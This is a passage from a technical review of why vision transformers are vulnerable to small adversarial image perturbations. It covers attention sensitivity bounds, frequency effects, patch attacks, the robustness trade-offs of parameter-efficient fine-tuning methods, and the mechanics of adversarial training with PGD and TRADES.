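Attention adds a source of sensitivity that convolutional layers don't have, since the weights it uses for averaging depend on the image. The standard measure of sensitivity is the Lipschitz constant. A function $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if, for all inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

The function $3x$ has a Lipschitz constant of 3 because it triples any change in its input, but $x^2$ has no Lipschitz constant because its slope grows without limit. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that dot-product attention, which vision transformers use, has no Lipschitz constant either.

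A simple case of self-attention, in which each token is a single number, shows why. Suppose one token is 0, half of the others are +10 and half are −10. Its score with every other token is 0, so it attends to all of them equally and its output is 0. Moving it to 0.01 changes its scores to +0.1 and −0.1, which shifts the weights towards the positive tokens and raises the output to about 1, a hundred times the change. If the other tokens were at +100 and −100, the same move would produce an output of about 76. The amplification grows without limit as the other tokens spread further apart.

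This theorem alone doesn't explain why real models fail. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that actual inputs are bounded, so attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on them. Layer normalisation also fixes the length of a 768-entry token at about 28 before the learned rescaling. Ordinary convolutional networks have a global Lipschitz constant, yet they fail at the same perturbation budgets. The useful quantity is the local constant, which describes how much the network can amplify small changes around a particular image. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) collects several bounds on this constant, which grow with the number and size of the tokens.

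Yudin and colleagues derived a bound that also takes the attention weights into account. For one head,

$$\lVert J\rVert\le\lVert W^V\rVert\left(\lVert P\rVert+2\,\lVert X\rVert^2\,\lVert A\rVert\,\max_i\lVert M(P_i)\rVert\right).$$

$J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the head's output with respect to its input tokens. The norm of a matrix here is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Each of the other terms controls part of the amplification:

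- $W^V$ is the learned matrix that produces the value vectors. A large norm amplifies everything that passes through the head.
- $P$ is the table of attention weights, with one row per token. Its norm measures how strongly a change in the values passes through if the weights stay fixed.
- $X$ contains all the input tokens. Its norm appears squared, since a score multiplies one token by another and the resulting weights then multiply the tokens again.
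- $A$ combines the query and key matrices, divided by the square root of the head dimension. It determines how far the scores move when the tokens move.
- $M(P_i)$ is the derivative of the softmax for row $i$, and it determines how far the weights move when the scores move. Only the most sensitive row counts.

For a row of weights $p$, the softmax derivative is $M(p)=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}$. Its norm is $2q(1-q)$ if the row has only two non-zero weights, $1-q$ and $q$, and $1/N$ if the row is uniform over $N$ tokens. The last column below gives the approximate change in a token's attention weight when its score rises by 0.1.

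| Attention row | Norm of the softmax derivative | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|
| Even split between two tokens | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| 0.99 on one token, 0.01 on another | about 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Uniform over 197 tokens | about 0.005 | 0.0005 |

A row is therefore most sensitive to small changes in the scores when it splits its attention evenly between two tokens. Rows that put nearly all their attention on one token, or spread it evenly over all of them, barely change. Yudin and colleagues estimate that $\lVert X\rVert^2$ is on the order of the token length or the token count, whichever is greater, which gives about 768 for ViT-B/16. The second term in the brackets is then about 768 times $\lVert A\rVert$ if some row splits evenly between two tokens, and about 8 times $\lVert A\rVert$ if all rows are uniform.

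Yudin and colleagues compared their bound with earlier ones on 5,000 ImageNet images and found it tighter for every head and layer of a ViT-L. But the bound is only an upper limit on how much one head can amplify a perturbation, and a given one may not follow the direction that the head amplifies most.

They also tested a regulariser, JaSMin, which adds a penalty during fine-tuning that grows with an upper estimate of the softmax derivative for the most sensitive row in each head and layer. The basic version pushes attention towards being either uniform or fully concentrated. Another version, with a setting $k$, leaves more freedom to spread attention evenly over at least $k$ tokens. The table shows the results for ViT-B on CIFAR-100 and on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. PGD ran for only 4 steps and AutoAttack for 10.

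| Data and method | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD, 4/255 (%) | AutoAttack, 2/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ordinary fine-tuning | 91.05 | 13.11 | 2.10 |
| CIFAR-100, basic JaSMin | 88.83 | 18.90 | 3.62 |
| CIFAR-100, JaSMin with k = 10 | 91.08 | 15.47 | 2.45 |
| Imagenette, ordinary fine-tuning | 98.00 | 15.13 | 6.86 |
| Imagenette, JaSMin with k = 30 | 97.07 | 20.67 | 10.62 |
| Imagenette, JaSMin with k = 70 | 96.37 | 18.55 | 11.95 |

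The JaSMin penalty considerably reduced the network's local sensitivity on CIFAR-100, measured from the tokens onwards, and robust accuracy rose on both datasets, so attention sensitivity does contribute. But AutoAttack still fooled the model on roughly 90% or more of images, at half the usual budget. Perhaps most of the harmful amplification happens elsewhere, since JaSMin doesn't restrain the feed-forward steps, the patch embedding, or the other factors in the bound, and the network could enlarge any of these to compensate. Specformer, an older method that penalises the query, key and value matrices instead, reached only 3.05% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, with 90.06% clean accuracy, so controlling those matrices doesn't solve the problem either.

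Changing the attention formula gives another test. Differential attention computes two attention maps and subtracts a multiple $\lambda$ of the second from the first, to cancel attention to irrelevant parts of the input. Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, show how this can backfire. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the sizes of the two maps' gradients with respect to the perturbation, and $\theta$ the angle between them. The size $g$ of the combined gradient satisfies

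$$g^2=g_1^2+\lambda^2g_2^2-2\lambda g_1g_2\cos\theta.$$

When the two attention maps have gradients of equal size and $\lambda=0.8$, the usual starting value, subtraction produces a gradient 0.2 times that size if they point the same way and 1.8 times that size if they point in opposite directions. Takahashi and colleagues argue that training encourages opposite gradients, because subtraction sharpens attention only if the two maps respond differently to the same region.

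In experiments, attacks on models with differential attention generally succeeded at least as often as attacks on standard models. The gap was widest on datasets with few classes and narrower on ImageNet. These comparisons suggest that the attention mechanism helps cause the vulnerability, though many of them use very small transformers, with one layer by default. Stacking more layers made the differential models more resistant to small perturbations, apparently because each subtraction removes some of the disturbance that both attention maps share, but the benefit faded with larger perturbations.

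### Very large activations seem to steady the network

Some entries in a network's internal vectors, called massive activations, grow to thousands of times the size of the rest. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali et al., 2026) argues that they make a network less sensitive to small perturbations, although their size might suggest the opposite.

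Their reasoning starts from networks that use ReLU, a function that passes positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Such a network is linear within regions of its input space, and its behaviour changes at the boundaries, where some unit's input crosses zero. A representation $x$ lies at the distance

$$\frac{|w^{\top}x+b|}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

from the boundary of a unit with weights $w$ and offset $b$. If one entry of $x$ is about 2,000 and the unit gives it a weight of 0.1, that entry alone contributes 200. Small changes in the other entries then can't easily push the sum across zero. Fahradyan and colleagues prove that a sufficiently large activation keeps a whole neighbourhood of the input clear of every boundary, provided that it dominates the representation in each layer and the weights don't cancel it. The proof covers fully connected ReLU networks with residual connections.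 It doesn't cover attention or layer normalisation, and standard vision transformers use GELU, which bends smoothly.

Fahradyan and colleagues also followed several networks through training, including a ViT-Tiny on CIFAR-10 and a ViT-Small on Imagenette. As massive activations grew, fewer boundaries lay close to the images and accuracy under AutoAttack rose. In the ViT-Small, the massive activations were in the CLS token, which the classifier reads. These are correlations, and many other things change during training, so they then set the four largest activations in the ViT-Tiny to zero and measured how many predictions stayed the same under attack. As a control, they set four random activations to zero.

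| ViT-Tiny | Clean accuracy (%) | Predictions unchanged under attack (%) | Count of nearby boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 71.88 | 39.84 | 47.55 |
| Four largest activations set to zero | 59.38 | 21.88 | 61.97 |
| Four random activations set to zero | 71.72 | 38.75 | 47.20 |

Removing the largest activations nearly halved the share of stable predictions, while removing random ones made almost no difference. This is evidence that the largest activations play a causal role, but the loss of 12.5 points in clean accuracy shows that the intervention damaged the network more generally. The measure also counts a prediction as stable even if it was originally wrong. Fahradyan and colleagues don't state the attack budget for this comparison, but in the training curves for their vision transformers they used 0.0025, which is less than one colour step.

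Layer normalisation is another reason for caution. In a token with 768 entries, one of them 2,000 and the rest around 1, normalisation divides the entries by the token's spread, about 72, so the ordinary entries shrink to roughly 0.014. If the large entry is removed, they stay near 1, and the next layer receives inputs, including any perturbation in them, some 70 times larger than in training. Zeroing four random small entries causes no such shift, so the control can't distinguish the effect of losing a stabilising mechanism from the effect of badly scaled inputs. It is also unclear whether the result would hold in large pretrained encoders, since these vision transformers were small and trained on small datasets.

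### Coarse and fine detail

An image's low frequencies are its gradual changes in brightness and colour, and its high frequencies are its edges, fine texture and other rapid changes. Vision transformers and convolutional networks depend on them differently. *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022) reports that ViT-B beats a ResNet on images that contain only low frequencies but does worse on images that contain only high frequencies. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022), removing high frequencies likewise hurt convolutional networks more than transformers.

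The usual explanation is that attention averages tokens. If neighbouring tokens alternate between +1 and −1, their average is 0 and the alternation disappears. *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) proves that attention acts as a low-pass filter, which weakens high frequencies relative to low ones. In this analysis, residual connections, multiple heads and feed-forward steps slow the loss but can't restore high frequencies separately from low ones. *How Do Vision Transformers Work?* (2022) also found that attention almost always reduced the high-frequency part of a ViT's internal signal. But the feed-forward steps increased it, so the whole network isn't simply a chain of smoothing filters.

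Low-pass attention also can't fully explain why vision transformers resist fine-grained perturbations better. Attention averages across the grid of tokens, which is 14 by 14 in ViT-B/16, but a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel fits inside a single patch. The linear embedding turns that pattern into token entries before attention begins. If the same pattern appears in every patch, it is constant across the grid, so averaging leaves it intact.

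Shao and colleagues measured that resistance directly. They computed PGD perturbations, separated the low frequencies from the high ones, and added only one of the two sets to the image. The table shows the percentage of images that each model classified correctly at a budget of 0.01, about 2.5 colour steps. The last model is a hybrid that replaces the raw patches with features from a ResNet.

| Model | Clean | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only | Full perturbation |
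|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7 | 55.8 | 33.4 | 0.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.2 | 50.2 | 47.5 | 1.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.6 | 59.0 | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7 | 76.4 | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B/16 with ResNet features | 84.0 | 79.0 | 7.3 | 0.1 |

High-frequency perturbations alone ruined the convolutional networks' accuracy, while ViT-B/16 still classified a third of the images correctly and ViT-L/16 nearly half. Low-frequency perturbations lowered ViT-L/16's accuracy by 29 points and ConvNeXt-S's by only about 6. These results fit the finding in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?* that ViTs are vulnerable to low-frequency noise and ResNets to high-frequency noise.

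Adding ResNet features to ViT-B/16, which makes it a hybrid, is the closest thing here to an intervention. It lowered accuracy under high-frequency perturbations from 33.4% to 7.3%, even though the attention layers remained. Shao and colleagues suggest that convolutional layers lead the model to use edges and lines, which improve clean accuracy but are easy to disturb. They liken these to Ilyas and colleagues' non-robust features. The match is only partial, because low-frequency perturbations also cause errors, so some low-frequency features must be fragile too.

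The percentages probably overstate how well any model withstands a single band of frequencies. Shao and colleagues filtered the perturbation after it was finished, so PGD never optimized an attack restricted to low or high frequencies. Their low-frequency filter keeps only 2% of the frequency components, while their high-frequency filter keeps 73%, so comparisons between those two columns are unreliable. Comparisons between models are safer, and the differences between models disappear with the full perturbation.

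### When a few patches capture the attention

Some attackers can alter only a few patches but can change them freely. Because attention is global, one altered patch can affect every token in a layer, and the attention scores determine how strongly. Suppose a token has a score of 0 with all 197 tokens, so that each receives 1/197 of its attention. If altering a patch raises its score to 5.3, that patch receives half of the attention. At a score of 8, it receives 94%, and the attending token receives little except the altered patch's value vector. Moderate query and key values can produce such scores. If all 64 entries of a query and a key equal 1, their dot product is 64, and dividing by 8 gives a score of 8.

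Every token in the layer compares its query with the altered patch's key. If many queries point in similar directions, many tokens can attend strongly to that patch at once, and they all carry its content into the next layer.

This calculation shows what attention permits, not how often an attack achieves it. Takahashi and colleagues, summarising earlier work, describe vision transformers as especially susceptible to patch attacks because each token can draw on the whole image. Bai and colleagues' comparison doesn't support this, since their transformer resisted patch attacks better than the convolutional network until they changed the augmentation. Global attention lets a patch influence tokens across the image, but this evidence doesn't show which architecture is easier to attack.

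### Is widely spread attention safer?

If a few patches can capture attention, it seems sensible to train the model to spread it widely. Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) do this in *PatchGuard* to find defects in industrial images and abnormal regions in medical scans. They define a layer's attention degree as the average number of tokens that each token attends to. They divided BraTS scans into five groups by the attention degree in the last layer of a ViT-B. In groups with a higher degree, PGD did less damage to the model's ability to locate abnormalities. This held for both an ordinary model and an adversarially trained one. But it is a correlation between groups of images, and scans with a higher attention degree may be easier for some other reason.

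Nafez and colleagues add a theoretical argument that producing a given change in the output takes a larger change to the input tokens when attention is widely spread than when each token attends only to itself. However, they derive an upper limit on the size of the input change, and a higher limit doesn't force the attacker to use a larger perturbation. The argument therefore supports their conclusion but doesn't prove it.

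The bound by Yudin and colleagues gives a different picture, because it treats both extremes as stable. For 197 tokens, its two attention-dependent factors take these values:

| Attention pattern | Norm of the attention table | Norm of the softmax derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over all tokens | 1 | about 0.005 |
| Each token attends only to itself | 1 | 0 |
| All tokens attend to the same token | about 14 | 0 |

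By this measure, a token that attends only to itself is no less stable than one that attends to everything. Concentrated attention is a problem when all tokens focus on the same one, because any change to that token's values then reaches all the others. Uniform attention is stable according to both Yudin and colleagues' bound and PatchGuard, but the two differ on fully concentrated attention. They could both be right about the range in which real models operate, since attention divided between two or three tokens becomes less sensitive if it either spreads over more tokens or settles on one.

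On MVTec AD, a set of industrial images, PatchGuard reached a detection score of 71.1 under a 1,000-step PGD attack at 8/255, while none of ten earlier methods exceeded 13.7. The score is the chance, in percent, that the model ranks a random defective image above a random normal one. Without an attack, PatchGuard scored 88.1, compared with 99.9 for the best earlier method. The gain under attack can't be credited to attention alone, because PatchGuard's training combines a loss that encourages wide attention with adversarial perturbations and artificial defects.

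Local stability also gives limited protection against a patch attack. If an altered patch draws half of the attention in a row that was uniform, and the other 196 tokens share the rest, the norm of the softmax derivative rises from about 0.005 to about 0.25, making the row about 50 times as sensitive. Against perturbations spread over the whole image, averaging helps only if the changes to different tokens are unrelated. Uniform attention over 197 tokens shrinks independent random changes by a factor of about 14, but it does not shrink a change that pushes every token in the same direction, and a PGD attack can search for one.

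## What does ordinary fine-tuning do to robustness?

Most developers fine-tune a pretrained model on images from their own task, without adversarial examples or a robustness objective. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) took a ViT-Base pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned it with seven methods on several datasets, producing 231 models in all. They repeatedly tested the models against attacks during training. Robust accuracy at first rose along with clean accuracy, then fell as training continued.

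Li and colleagues attacked the models using PGD with a budget of 1/255 and 15 iterations, each moving a colour value by a quarter of that budget. They ran the attack every 50 training steps up to step 700 and less often after that. The models change fastest within the first pass or two through the data, so testing once per pass would have been too coarse.

### The seven methods

All seven methods train a new classifier for the task, but they differ in what else they change. The percentages below are the share of the model's parameters that each method trains.

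- Full fine-tuning updates everything (100%).
- Linear probing trains only the classifier (0.01%), so the encoder turns each image into the same vector as before.
- BitFit trains the biases (0.13%), which are the constants a layer adds after multiplying by its weights.
- LoRA (1.19%) keeps a weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two narrow trained matrices, so the layer computes $W_0x+BAx$. For a 768-by-768 matrix and a width of 8, $A$ and $B$ hold 12,288 numbers in place of 589,824. Li and colleagues applied LoRA to all four attention matrices.
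- Adapter (2.03%) inserts a small network near the attention step. It shrinks each token from 768 numbers to 96, applies GELU and expands the result again.
- Compacter (0.07%) inserts a network of the same shape but builds its matrices from Kronecker products, in which each entry of one small matrix multiplies a whole copy of another. A few trained numbers can then define a large matrix.
- IA3 (0.07%) multiplies the keys, the values and the feed-forward activations by trained factors, one for each entry.

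### Robust accuracy peaks early

The clearest accuracy curves are for Caltech-256 (30,607 images in 256 classes). With BitFit, LoRA, Adapter and full fine-tuning, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 training steps. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% near step 400, then fell to about 10% at convergence. It fell slightly more gradually with LoRA and Adapter.

The rise probably has little to do with resistance to attack. A classifier with random weights gets about one image in 256 right, and robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so robust accuracy has to start near zero and climb as the model learns the classes. The fall is more informative. Near step 400, clean accuracy was no higher than about 90%, so more than one in four of the correctly classified images withstood the attack. At convergence, roughly one in nine did.

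A flaw in the attack is unlikely to explain the fall in robustness. PGD with the usual loss is less effective against very confident models, and models tend to grow more confident as training continues, so this flaw would make the later robustness figures too high.

Li and colleagues suggest that the new parameters first learn to use the pretrained representations, and that the model later picks up non-robust features, fragile patterns in the new dataset that add the last points of accuracy. They didn't measure which features the models used, though, and there is some evidence against a general rule that networks learn robust features first. In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) trained ResNet-50 models on the robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 that Ilyas and colleagues had built. If robust features came first, perturbations computed on the two kinds of model should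 have shown opposite trends during training in how well they fooled other networks. Instead, both kinds worked best partway through training and then became less effective. Gubri and colleagues trained their models from scratch and measured transfer between models, so their result weakens the explanation for fine-tuned vision transformers but doesn't rule it out.

Li and colleagues report the same rise and fall in robust accuracy for all seven methods, but linear probing can't teach the encoder new features. If robust accuracy falls there too, the cause must be how the classifier weights features the encoder learned in pretraining.

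These numbers also depend on the attack budget of 1/255, which lets each colour value move by a single step, a quarter of what many robustness studies allow. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), which fine-tunes CLIP for robustness, uses 1/255 as its base setting and treats 2/255 and 4/255 as stronger attacks. In Shao and colleagues' tests, an ordinary ViT-B/16 already had close to zero accuracy at about 1.3 steps, so the 25% peak would very likely fall to almost nothing at 4/255.

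### Which method gives the best trade-off?

Every checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training) has a clean accuracy and a robust accuracy. Li and colleagues plotted these pairs and discarded any checkpoint that another one beat on both measures. The remaining points form the Pareto frontier, which shows how much robust accuracy a method can achieve at each level of clean accuracy. To compare methods, they extended the two ends of the frontier and measured the area it encloses, with a larger area being better.

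| Dataset | BitFit | Compacter | IA3 | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Adapter | Linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Caltech-256 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Stanford Dogs | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

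BitFit did best on the two easier tasks, with areas 81.5% above the average on CIFAR-10 and 75% above it on CIFAR-100. Compacter came first on the three harder ones, by 24% on Caltech-256, 34.6% on CUB-200 and 57.5% on Stanford Dogs. (The paper's text attaches some of these percentages to the wrong datasets. The ones here follow from its areas.)

Li and colleagues conclude that changes at the periphery of the model, such as to biases, suit easy tasks, while changes in or around the attention layers suit hard ones. Their areas support the first claim better than the second. Compacter beats BitFit by only 0.01 on each hard dataset, and the areas have no error bars. LoRA and Adapter also work in or around attention, yet they have the two smallest areas on Caltech-256, below even linear probing. Compacter, BitFit and IA3 train the fewest parameters inside the network and have the largest areas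 on Caltech-256 and CUB-200, but when Li and colleagues varied the size and location of the updates, neither consistently predicted the finished model's robustness. BitFit looks like a reasonable default for someone who has to choose without testing, as it came first or second on all five datasets.

A brief peak in robust accuracy also raises the area under the curve. The area can't exceed the highest robust accuracy on the curve, if both are on a scale from 0 to 1, so BitFit must have reached about 33% on Caltech-256 at some point, and "about 25%" is a loose summary of the four curves. Li and colleagues note that BitFit tends to peak higher and degrade faster. A developer who trains to convergence doesn't benefit from that peak, and the finished models could well rank differently.

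A further limit is that the five datasets are small, with roughly 10,000 to 60,000 images each. Li and colleagues also tried Places365, which has about 1.8 million images, but the models reached only about 50% clean accuracy and 5% robust accuracy, too low to show a trend.

### A toy model and its bound

Li and colleagues motivate their experiments with a simplified model adapted from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). Each input has a label $y$ of +1 or −1, one feature that correlates strongly with the label, and $d$ weak features. Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, so $\eta$ measures how informative each weak feature is about the label.

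The pretrained classifier ignores the strong feature, gives each weak one a weight of $1/d$, and predicts the sign of the sum. Fine-tuning adds another $1/d$ to $k$ of the weights. Li and colleagues treat these additions as though they brought in $k$ new, independent features. The sum, multiplied by $y$, then has mean $(k+d)\eta/d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{k+d}/d$. For 99% accuracy the mean must be at least 2.33 standard deviations above zero, which gives

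$$\frac{k+d}{d}\,\eta\ \ge\ 2.33\,\frac{\sqrt{k+d}}{d}\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \eta\ge\frac{2.33}{\sqrt{k+d}}.$$

With $d=10{,}000$, the bound is 0.0233 if fine-tuning changes nothing ($k=0$) and 0.0165 if it changes every weight ($k=d$). Li and colleagues infer that full fine-tuning lets a model reach high accuracy by combining features that are each less informative, and that this makes the model more vulnerable.

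A smaller $\eta$ makes the classifier more vulnerable. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) describes how, in this setting, an attacker who can shift every weak feature by $2\eta$ defeats a classifier that averages them. The shift turns a mean of $\eta$ into $-\eta$, so accuracy falls from 99% to 1%. *Towards Robust Dataset Learning* (2022) proves a similar result, with accuracy falling from over 99% on clean data to under 0.2% under attack.

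But $\eta$ is a property of the data, and fine-tuning a model doesn't change the data. The two values of the bound describe two different datasets, one with slightly more informative features than the other. On any single dataset, the same shift of $2\eta$ defeats the classifier whatever $k$ is. The bound gives how informative the features must be for 99% accuracy, so it doesn't show how fine-tuning changes a model's robustness.

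The derivation also has an error. Raising a feature's weight from $1/d$ to $2/d$ doubles both its signal and its noise without adding independent evidence. The variance of the sum is therefore $(d+3k)/d^2$, not $(d+k)/d^2$, and the bound becomes $2.33\sqrt{d+3k}/(d+k)$.

| Weights changed, out of 10,000 | Published bound on η | Corrected bound on η |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0233 | 0.0233 |
| 1,000 | 0.0222 | 0.0242 |
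| 10,000 | 0.0165 | 0.0233 |

Changing every weight doubles the sum without changing its sign, so the fully fine-tuned classifier makes the same predictions as the pretrained one. Full fine-tuning appears to have an effect only because of the independence assumption.

The 2018 model contains a trade-off between accuracy and robustness that depends on the strong feature. Suppose that feature is right 95% of the time and the attacker can't flip it. A classifier that uses it alone has 95% accuracy with or without an attack. Any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% under attack, because it has to rely on the weak features. A model of fine-tuning could show robustness being lost if it started with weight on the strong feature and moved it to the weak ones. Li and colleagues' version can't show this because the strong feature has zero weight throughout. The evidence for the decline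 therefore comes from the experiments, which show it clearly on Caltech-256.

### Pictures in another style

The trade-off didn't appear when Li and colleagues changed the style of the test pictures instead of attacking them. They used DomainNet, which contains 586,575 images in six domains: photographs, paintings, sketches, clip art, infographics and quick drawings. They fine-tuned models on one domain and tested them on the other five. Accuracy on the unfamiliar domains rose with ordinary accuracy, levelled off below it, and dipped only slightly late in training. Full fine-tuning reached the highest average, 73%, and linear probing the lowest, 61%. These results don't show how blur or noise would affect the models, which Li and colleagues left to future work.

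Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) had earlier found the opposite ranking in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They adapted a ResNet-50 to DomainNet sketches and tested it on other styles, where linear probing reached 79.7% and full fine-tuning 55.5%. Across ten such tests, full fine-tuning was about 2 points better than linear probing on familiar data and 7 points worse on shifted data.

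"Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution" traces the loss of accuracy on shifted data to the random classifier at the start of fine-tuning. While the classifier is still inaccurate, the gradients change the encoder a good deal, mainly in the directions that the training images occupy. The classifier then fits these changed features, but unfamiliar images still produce features closer to the old ones. Training the classifier first and then the whole network avoided most of this problem and beat full fine-tuning by about 10 percentage points on shifted data.

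Both results can be right, because Kumar and colleagues expect linear probing to outperform full fine-tuning only when the pretrained features already suit the shifted data. With a weaker pretrained encoder, they too found that full fine-tuning did better on unfamiliar images. ImageNet-21k consists mainly of photographs, so features learned from it may suit sketches and quick drawings poorly, and Li and colleagues' models would then have benefited more from changing them.

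Feature distortion doesn't explain the adversarial results nearly as well, because the pretrained features were already easy to attack. Linear probing leaves those features intact, yet it has one of the smallest areas on every dataset in the table of frontiers.

Accuracy on shifted data can also rise while a model loses its advantage over other models. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) compared a model's accuracy on shifted images with the accuracy typical of other models with equal clean accuracy. Pretrained convolutional networks did better than this baseline in the middle of fine-tuning. By the end, their advantage had shrunk, and on one new ImageNet test set it had vanished, even though their accuracy on the shifted images was still rising.

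### What early stopping could save

If robust accuracy peaks at step 400, the simplest remedy is to stop there. On Caltech-256 that would keep about 15 points of robust accuracy at 1/255. The price is some clean accuracy, as robustness on the three harder datasets fell steeply while the models gained their last 10 points. On CIFAR-10 it stayed fairly stable over the last 2 points, so stopping early gains little there. The developer also has to attack the model during training to find the peak, because the clean accuracy curve doesn't reveal it. And the attack still succeeds on about three quarters of the images at the best checkpoint, with colour values moving by one step at most. (Early stopping also helps in adversarial training, as *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) found, but there it preserves robustness that the training itself has built.)

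Early stopping helps less on shifted data. Kumar and colleagues chose the best checkpoint from full fine-tuning using the shifted test images, which no developer could do in practice. Average accuracy on those images rose only from 59.3% to 61.3%, still well below that of linear probing.

Stopping training early in only part of the network may work better for common corruptions. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, found that the shallow layers of convolutional networks respond most consistently to clean and corrupted versions of an image early in training. Freezing those layers early while the deeper ones kept training raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.5%. Resetting the shallow layers to an earlier state partway through training raised it to 43.1%. However, these networks started from random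 weights. A pretrained encoder's shallow layers have already been fully trained, so freezing them at the start of fine-tuning can only preserve whatever robustness they have left.

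## How does adversarial fine-tuning work, and what does it gain?

Adversarial fine-tuning aims to build robustness rather than preserve it, by attacking the model throughout training and teaching it the correct labels for the attacked images. Adversarial training is the broader term for the same procedure with any starting weights, including random ones. On ImageNet, the procedure has raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 from about zero to between 29% and 71%, depending on the model, the data and the amount of training.

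### One training step

Ordinary training looks for parameters with a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for parameters with a low average loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i).$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the developer's. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so PGD stands in for it. Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, used a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ran ten PGD steps of 2/255 each. One training step then goes like this:

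1. Take a batch of labelled images and add a random change within the budget to each.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run the ten PGD steps on the pixels.
3. Hold the perturbations fixed. Run the attacked images through the network and compare its predictions with the true labels.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and update them.

For the next batch, training computes a new attack against the updated weights. Perturbations stored from an earlier model would be much less effective, just as Pulfer and colleagues' attacks on public encoders were after full fine-tuning.

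Step 3 treats the perturbation as a constant, although it depends on the weights. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to the weights equals the gradient computed with the perturbation fixed at the value that maximizes the loss. PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the justification is approximate.

### The TRADES loss

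The objective above contains no clean images. Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2019, TRADES, which handles accuracy and stability separately:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\beta\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_i)\,\Vert\,p_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)\big)\Big].$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the list of class probabilities the model gives for image $x$. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second term uses the KL divergence, which is zero when two lists of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. This term penalises any change in the prediction caused by a perturbation within the budget, whether or not the original prediction was right. During training, the attack searches for the perturbation that causes the largest such change.

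Suppose there are two classes, and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the attacked one. The clean loss is 0.105 and the divergence is 0.226. With $\beta=1$ the total loss is 0.33, and about a third of it comes from the clean image. With $\beta=6$ the total is 1.46, and nearly all of it comes from the divergence. A high $\beta$ therefore favours robustness, but it can lower clean accuracy, because a model that gave every image the same probabilities would have a divergence of zero.

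Mo and colleagues tested TRADES on three very small transformers and two datasets. In all six cases, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was higher than with the standard objective, by 0.2 to 21 points. They used different augmentations for the two objectives, so the loss may not explain all of the improvement.

### Ten attack steps cost about ten times as much

Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, roughly the work of an ordinary training step. Training with ten attack steps per weight update therefore takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier estimate that building a robust network takes 3 to 30 times as long as building an ordinary one.

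Adversarial training can be made less computationally demanding in several ways. *Adversarial Training* (2024), a survey, describes methods that perturb only some of the training images. Most large ImageNet runs instead use one to three attack steps per batch, which can be too few. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) trained several sizes of XCiT, a vision transformer whose attention compares features, rather than tokens, with one another. With a single attack step in training, the 104-million-parameter model did slightly better than the 46-million-parameter one against ten-step PGD (52.2% against 51.5%) but worse under AutoAttack (43.8% against 45.2%). A second attack step in training raised the larger model's AutoAttack result to 47.6%. The single-step attack had apparently become too weak to expose the larger model's remaining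 errors, which testing with PGD alone would not have revealed.

### Getting a vision transformer to train at all

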